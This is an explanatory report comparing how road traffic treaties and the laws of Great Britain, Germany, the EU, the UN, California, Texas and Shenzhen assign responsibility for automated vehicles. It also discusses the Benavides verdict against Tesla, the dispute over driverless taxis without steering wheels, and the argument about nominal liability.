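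### The driver in the road traffic treaties

The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. The 1968 Vienna Convention has almost the same rule. Both treaties mention guiding animals in the same sentence as controlling vehicles, so their drafters were probably not thinking of software.

These rules never clearly prohibited automated driving. Bryant Walker Smith argued in 2012 that a car probably complies with the Geneva Convention if a person can intervene in its operation. His argument applies well to a car with a supervising driver, but it is hard to extend to a taxi whose remote staff can advise it without being able to brake it.

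Countries have amended the Vienna Convention twice to deal with the problem. Since 2016, a system that affects how a vehicle is driven has complied with the rule on control if it meets international technical standards, or if the driver can override it or switch it off, but the first amendment still required a driver. Since July 2022, under a new Article 34 bis, a vehicle counts as having a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and traffic law. This exception applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so an automated taxi that is legal in Germany may be illegal in France.

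A similar attempt to amend the Geneva Convention did not gain enough support. The United States is a party to that treaty but not to the Vienna Convention, so Smith's argument still matters there.

Article 34 bis allows a country to count software as the driver, but it does not establish who is responsible in place of a human driver. A country that does this still has to decide who is fined when the software runs a red light.

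### Seven sets of rules

The table covers vehicles that are driving themselves. With partial automation, the person in the driving seat is still legally the driver.

| Rules | Who answers for a traffic offence | Who pays for a crash | What remote staff must be able to do | What the vehicle or company must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The company behind the system, through regulatory penalties | The vehicle's insurer first | Detect and respond to problems, if nobody on board can take over | Data that the authorisation requires |
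| Germany | The vehicle's keeper or technical supervisor, for breaching their own duties | The keeper, even without fault | Approve manoeuvres, switch off the system, contact passengers | Position, software status, remote commands and other data |
| EU type approval | Left to national law | Left mostly to national law | Assist if the design needs it, but not drive | Safety-related events |
| Draft UN regulation | Left to national law | Left to national law | Only remote termination has a definition | Safety-related data |
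| California | The manufacturer receives a notice | Whoever is liable under ordinary civil law | Talk to emergency crews at the vehicle | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision |
| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system | Whoever is liable under ordinary civil law | No general duty to drive or supervise | Data from a recording device |
| Shenzhen, China | The owner or manager, if there is no driver | The owner or manager, who may recover the money from the maker | No separate role in the liability rules | At least 90 seconds before a crash or fault |

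Unlike the others, the rules in the third and fourth rows determine which vehicles manufacturers may sell. A valid EU approval does not by itself settle who is to blame for a particular crash.

### Great Britain's user-in-charge

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, most of which applies in Great Britain, divides the driver's responsibilities among three parties:

- The authorised self-driving entity is the company that answers for how the car drives itself. It will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer.
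- The user-in-charge is a person in the car who is in a position to drive but is not driving. Some cars will need one and others will not.
- The licensed operator is a company that oversees trips with no user-in-charge, such as rides in a driverless taxi.

A car can qualify only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene if needed. A partly automated car therefore doesn't qualify, whatever its manufacturer calls it. The government must also design its safety principles to make qualifying cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

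Suppose a woman is reading in the driving seat when her authorised car runs a red light. She cannot be prosecuted for it, because the car was driving. The regulator can fine the company, make it correct the fault, or suspend the authorisation. She is still responsible for things that have little to do with driving, such as insuring the car.

Suppose the car then asks her to take over, and she carries on reading. She loses her immunity when the transition period ends, even if she has not touched the wheel. But the government can authorise the car only if the warning gives her enough time and the car can deal safely with her failure to respond. The user-in-charge therefore has an easier task than a supervising driver.

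Whether a court can punish the user-in-charge may depend on exactly when the car asked her to take over. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares the car's data storage system to an aircraft's black box. The system records whether the software was driving, whether it asked the user-in-charge to take over, and when it detected a collision or a serious fault. Without these records, she and the manufacturer could each claim that the other had been in charge.

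Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove how the software failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Making the insurer pay is not unfair, even though it has no control over the car, because nobody is blaming it.

Each authorised company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government. If the company lies or withholds information, she can also be guilty of an offence unless she took proper precautions. This is unusually close to the tracing condition, because it gives a particular person a reason to find out what the company knows. The rule would suit a case like the Cruise crash, where the company did not fully explain what its car had done. But it covers only her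 duty over information, and she need not have the power to change how the car brakes.

Most of the scheme has not yet taken effect. The government has aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, and brought forward its plans for pilot passenger services to spring 2026.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the automated driving from outside the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes.

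Suppose a driverless minibus finds a lorry blocking its lane. It stops, sends the supervisor information about the scene, and proposes crossing the solid line. The supervisor must assess the manoeuvre and can approve it if it would not endanger anyone. If the minibus reports a fault that requires it to stop driving, she must switch the system off. Once the minibus has reached a minimal risk condition, she must contact the passengers and take any necessary safety measures.

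She can carry out these duties from a control room. The vehicle has to avoid collisions itself and come to a safe stop if it loses its connection, and the law does not require her to watch the whole trip or steer round a child. Germany's detailed rules, issued in 2022, also require her to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, which is a higher requirement than most remote assistants face.

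The keeper (*Halter* in German) is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense. Keepers were already liable for most crashes in Germany, even if they had done nothing wrong. With automated driving, the limit on this strict liability is €10 million for deaths and injuries in one crash, twice the usual amount. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor.

Besides paying for damage, the keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The keeper must also store 13 categories of data, including the vehicle's position, speed, software status, network delay, and any commands sent to it from outside. If the supervisor approved crossing the solid line, an investigator can find out when she did so and how good her connection was.

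A bus company could do all this without knowing how the software recognises a cyclist. German law partly addresses this problem by giving the manufacturer separate duties, including a risk assessment and training for the people who run the vehicle. No single person takes over the driver's whole role, but those who share it mostly have duties they can carry out.

### European and United Nations approval

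Manufacturers need type approval to sell a vehicle model in the European Union. The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. These rules let a remote intervention operator help a vehicle but not drive it.

Until recently, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each automated type in the EU per year, according to the text published by Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The change took effect on 24 March. The Commission did not start with driverless taxis on city streets, which are a much harder case.

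A separate EU directive treats software as a product. It allows people injured by a defective product to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But each member state still decides whom to punish for running a red light.

The United Nations regulation is further from taking effect than some headlines suggested. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for identical rules under two agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A vehicle approved in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States and China, supported the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not oblige countries to recognise one another's approvals.

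The regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally numbered 185, was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July. It will enter into force on the day of its adoption unless at least 13 of the 62 parties (more than one-fifth) object within six months, by the end of January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it would enter into force in roughly a month, which does not match the six-month period in the notification.

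Under the draft, manufacturers have to show that their vehicles drive at least as well as a competent human. They must also have outsiders audit their safety management, monitor the vehicles after sale, and record safety data. This resembles the certification Missy Cummings proposed, but adds duties for the manufacturer that continue after approval.

How much a recording shows depends partly on the period it covers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April proposal to require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Such a recording would have covered the whole period in which Uber's software tried to classify the pedestrian in Tempe, but not Uber's decision months earlier to remove the second employee from the car.

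The draft is weakest on remote staff. According to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary of a paper by WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, WMG counted 19 references to something "remote" in the text, which defines only remote termination. WMG asked for a later version to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. Without these definitions, two countries could approve the same taxi but expect its control room staff to do quite different things.

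### California, Texas and Shenzhen

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn, but had no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. The manufacturer must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the manufacturer's permit.

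A notice may be more useful than a fine. A few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo, while a series of notices could show the department that a fleet has a dangerous fault. The manufacturer can also change the software in every car, which no ticketed driver could do.

The same law deals with some of the problems at emergency scenes. Driverless cars must have a voice link through which emergency crews can talk to remote staff. Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must send the cars that instruction within two minutes. This gives an officer at a fire some control over cars that have not yet arrived, so she doesn't have to rely on each one recognising her cones.

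A person injured in an automated vehicle crash in California has to rely mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability law. The manufacturer needs at least $5 million of insurance or other financial cover. It must also keep for three years the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so Waymo could receive citations in Austin when its cars passed school buses. Holding the owner responsible makes sense if it also writes the software and runs the fleet, as Waymo does. A company that only bought the system might be unable to correct a fault in it.

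A 2017 Texas law prevents cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles, so Austin's council could not have excluded Waymo from streets around schools. New state rules, which EMS1 reported in June 2026, add a licensing requirement and strengthen oversight, giving state officials more power over the fleets. The people who know a particular street best still have to persuade those officials to act.

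Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, in force since 2022, hold the driver responsible for traffic violations and for compensating harm when the vehicle's side is liable. If a fully automated vehicle has no driver, its owner or manager bears these responsibilities. Whoever pays can recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

The victim therefore knows whom to ask for money. The person who pays first could be a taxi operator with no access to the software, who would then have to prove that it was defective to recover the money from the company that wrote it. The recorded data, which must cover at least 90 seconds before a crash or fault, could help her. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is writing compulsory national standards for Levels 3 and 4, with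 stronger requirements for training users.

### The Benavides verdict

These rules all concern cars that drive themselves. Far more people use partial automation, where the law holds the driver responsible and the hard question is how much blame the manufacturer shares.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

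Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the company had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he admitted he had not been watching the road.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

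The trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said from the start that it would appeal, which would take the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. A successful appeal could change the award or the division of fault.

The verdict is a better match for how control was shared than the legal outcome in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the supervising driver. McGee could have looked up, but Tesla, not McGee, decided where Autopilot would switch on and how the car checked his attention. A civil jury can account for both facts by dividing responsibility, while a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty.

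Another jury could have chosen 50 and 50 on the same evidence, so the percentages do not measure control. The verdict also does not bind later juries. The punitive damages may do more to change designs, since they cost Tesla over four times as much as its share of the compensation. Any such effect comes years late, because the crash happened in 2019 and drivers had used several newer versions of the software by the time the jury decided.

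### With or without a steering wheel

Should someone inside a driverless taxi be able to take over? In 2026, US federal regulators and the Minneapolis city council gave opposite answers.

On 30 July, NHTSA cleared Amazon's subsidiary Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, though Zoox still needed state and local approval. In June, the agency had proposed allowing driverless taxis without brake pedals, a rule still pending at the end of July, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the old standards assumed a human driver because nobody had imagined anything else.

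Removing the steering wheel makes responsibility clearer, because no company could blame a passenger for failing to steer. It also leaves the public more dependent on evidence about the software. ABC News quotes the general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complaining that Zoox provided promises without data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected that most companies do not report how far their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

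In September, Minneapolis council members proposed requiring every driverless taxi to carry a human monitor with a driving licence, paid at least the minimum wage. The monitor would sit in the driving seat with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. The council passed the ordinance by seven votes to six on 1 October, FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles* reports. It would have taken effect a year later.

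Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed his city's proposed rule, saying, "Requiring a driver in a driverless car doesn't make sense" (FOX 9, *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*). Supporters fell short of the nine votes they needed to override him, as FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported on 15 October, so Minneapolis has no such rule. Neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study instead.

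The proposed Minneapolis ordinance was partly about jobs. Robin Wonsley, who helped write it, warned of safety risks but said that "most importantly" the cars would displace thousands of workers, according to CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles*. Waymo called the ordinance a de facto ban. A city may have good reasons to protect drivers' incomes, but those reasons are not evidence that requiring human monitors in the cars would make the streets safer.

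As a safety measure, the ordinance would have brought back the supervising driver, with all the difficulties of that role. But if a taxi blocked an ambulance, she could have driven the taxi away at once, while a remote assistant might still have been working through a queue. Emergency crews cannot drive a Zoox out of the way because it has no steering wheel, so the company has to give them another way to move it. Regulators should ask the company to demonstrate that method before they let a vehicle without controls carry paying passengers.

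### Nominal liability and real control

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, argue that current rules often name someone as responsible without giving that person real control. They call this nominal liability. Legislators can make the driver liable for a crash without removing the confusion or boredom that caused it.

They base their argument on a workshop at Delft with 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The experts broadly agreed on several problems. Drivers overestimate what their cars can do, partly because manufacturers do too. Driving tests hardly prepare anyone to work with automation. The cars lack adequate backups for when a driver fails to respond, and regulators interpret vague rules in different ways. Competition pushes companies to release systems before the rules are ready.

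The views of eleven invited experts cannot show how common these problems are, and Calvert and Zgonnikov note that the statements do not necessarily reflect their own opinions. The article also describes Level 3 as if the driver had to monitor the system, so its criticism of constant monitoring applies to Level 2.

Still, their distinction gives a useful way to test the laws. A person has more than nominal responsibility if she understands what she answers for and can do something about it:

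| Person or company the law names | Knowledge of the system | Power over what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver using partial automation | Often poor | Can intervene, if she notices in time |
| British user-in-charge | Enough to answer a warning | Can take over after one |
| British authorised self-driving entity | High | Can change the software |
| German technical supervisor | Technical training | Can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off |
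| California manufacturer | High | Can change the software, the routes and the fleet's hours |
| Texas system owner or Shenzhen vehicle owner | Depends on who it is | Can withdraw the vehicle, but perhaps not repair it |

The driver using partial automation best fits Calvert and Zgonnikov's description. She is legally in charge of the whole trip but may not know the car's limits. Some drivers do know their duty, as McGee knew that he should be watching the road. But a driver has neither knowledge nor power when the software makes a sudden mistake that no instruction prepared her for. If the law holds her responsible for that mistake, the manufacturer has little reason to prevent it, unless a jury holds the manufacturer liable too, as one did in the Benavides case.

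This argument is less convincing for fully driverless cars under the British, German and Californian rules. These rules mostly place duties on companies that can carry them out, but they often lack a named individual with both the knowledge and the authority to act on a fault. Britain's nominated individual comes closest, and that person's duty would be stronger if the law also let them suspend the cars.

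Calvert and Zgonnikov also want safety certificates that regulators review whenever an update changes how a car behaves. Waymo's school-bus fault, which began with a software release, is a good reason for this. The draft UN regulation would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. That could reveal such a fault sooner, but it would be better to catch it before the update reached 3,000 cars.

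Their other main proposal is to assess drivers continuously, perhaps in modules like the training that doctors or pilots repeat during their careers. They argue that regulators can no longer test the driver and the car separately, because each has to handle the other's mistakes. A short test after a major update might be practical. Without something like it, a driver who passed her test in an ordinary car can become legally responsible for a new version of the software overnight.
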